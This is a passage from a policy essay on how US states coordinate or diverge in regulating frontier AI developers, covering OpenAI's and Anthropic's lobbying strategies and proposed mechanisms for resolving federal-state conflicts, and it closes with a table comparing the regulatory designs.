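States have already coordinated informally by borrowing each other's wording. According to MultiState, New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law, and the compromise used much of California's wording. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) quotes Governor Hochul as saying the law was "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Copying made New York's law more uniform with California's, but also weaker. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fine fell by 90 percent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

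Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut's 2026 AI law copies a smaller part of California's law, the whistleblower protections, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Protection against retaliation began in October 2026, and large developers need an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. A developer that already complies in California should be able to extend the same policy to Connecticut.

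OpenAI and Anthropic both try to influence this process, but they want different results. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) summarises POLITICO's reporting on their strategies. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, without Congress having to act. OpenAI urged Hochul to align New York's bill with California's instead of going beyond it.

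Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, then backed stronger bills in New York and Illinois. It now supports a still stricter proposal in Massachusetts that would require leading developers to hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. The attorney general would enforce the requirement. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's state and local policy work, told POLITICO: "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore."

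The strategies can overlap, as when both companies supported the Illinois audit. They also serve the companies' interests. Matching laws keep compliance cheap for OpenAI, while stricter laws could cost Anthropic's competitors more if Anthropic already does what those laws require. Tokmakov expects the patchwork to continue under either strategy, because 50 matching laws would still have 50 attorneys general to enforce them. Tokmakov, who sells compliance advice to AI companies, has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about enforcement is sound. Copying removes the differences between state laws, but a developer that breaks one promise can still face a penalty in every state.

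If each new law only adds to the duties in earlier ones, Anthropic can keep a coherent strategy by following the strictest law, because whatever satisfies that law also satisfies the others. This approach fails when states replace a duty instead of adding to it. If Massachusetts required evaluators from its own list and New York required auditors from another, neither law would be the strictest, and a developer would have to hire from both lists.

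OpenAI's strategy depends on states not changing their minds. New York aligned its law with California's in March 2026, but by November a proposal to expand New York's law was public. Fox-Sowell reports that the proposal could limit AI companies' use of computing resources, which none of the three laws does. In June, CSIS found that the "kill switch", a required means of shutting a model down completely, had lost support and was missing from the newer bills in New York, California, Illinois and Michigan. Spangler reports that three months later Hochul said New York could require one.

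States could copy each other's laws more reliably by adopting a model law and updating it together. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors has approved three model laws for state financial regulation, including one with a single set of standards for money transmission. No comparable body maintains the common text for frontier AI, so an improvement in one state spreads only if legislators elsewhere notice and copy it.

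### A rule for the conflicts themselves

The designs above give little guidance to a developer when a federal order forbids something that a state law requires. California's law gives the most guidance, because it yields to a federal contract that strictly conflicts with it. The New York and Illinois laws have no such provision. All three let a developer redact published documents to comply with federal law, but that permission doesn't cover incident reports to state officials.

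One solution is to name an official or court to settle conflicts between regulators. The federal government already has a procedure for some of its own agencies. A 1979 executive order requires agencies whose heads the president can remove at will to take their legal disputes to the US Attorney General before going to court. If the Commerce Department barred foreign experts from a model while another department insisted that those experts test it, the Attorney General could decide which instruction was lawful. But the developer can't start this procedure, and the order sets no deadline. The procedure would be much more useful if the developer could request a decision and receive it within a few days.

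The Attorney General is poorly placed to settle a dispute between a state and the federal government, because the office represents one of them. Congress could instead let a developer bring both authorities before a federal court and require the court to rule within a short period, such as ten days. The court would also need a temporary rule to apply until it decides. Keeping a disputed document secret in the meantime is usually safer, because the developer can publish it later but can't withdraw it from people who have read it. The exception is information that people need immediately to protect themselves.

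Another solution is to protect a developer that obeys one authority in good faith. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, shields companies from damages and penalties that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection can extend to informal pressure. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered planes late to Eastern Air Lines because officials had informally demanded priority for military work. In 1976 a federal appeals court let the company rely on the Act's protection.

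Protecting a company from state penalties when it obeys a federal order would be fair to the developer, but it could encourage unlawful orders. Suppose a state law requires publication and a federal order requires secrecy. The company would lose $100 million if it defied a valid order, or if it obeyed an invalid one and broke the state law. Without protection, it would expect to lose less by publishing if it thought the order was less than 50 percent likely to be valid. With protection, withholding would cost it nothing, so it would obey even an order that was almost certainly unlawful, and federal officials could in effect suspend the state law by sending a letter.

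Three conditions would limit this danger. The order should be in writing and name its legal basis, so that a court can review it. The developer should tell the state that it is withholding something, as far as the order allows, so that the state can challenge the order itself. And the protection should end when a court finds the order invalid. A request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 would fail the first condition, so a company would have a reason to ask officials to put their demands in writing. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive emergency procedure would also help, by reducing the number of federal orders that could create such a conflict.

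### Which design helps with which problem?

The table assumes that each design works as its supporters intend.

| Design | Duplication | Divergence | Direct conflict | Uncertainty about validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability clause | Reduces it once a state recognises a standard | Reduces it for the duties that the standard covers | Little effect | Reduces it slightly, by weakening the case for implied preemption |
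| One form and portal | Reduces it | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| One shared audit | Reduces it | Makes it cheaper, since one visit covers each state's extra rules | No effect | No effect |
| Joint examination | Reduces it | Reduces it if the states agree on what their rules mean | Little effect | No effect |
| Limit of two standards | Reduces it | Reduces it sharply | Reduces the chance, but two standards can still conflict | Can increase it, if the second standard needs federal permission |
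| National rules with state fraud powers | Ends repeated filings but not repeated lawsuits | Reduces it, unless settlements create new rules | Reduces it for publication duties | Reduces it if Congress defines the states' powers clearly |
| Copying between states | Can increase it, since matching laws repeat each other | Reduces it | Reduces the chance between states only | No effect |
| Rule for conflicts | No effect | No effect | Decides which order prevails, or protects the developer | Protects the developer until a court rules |
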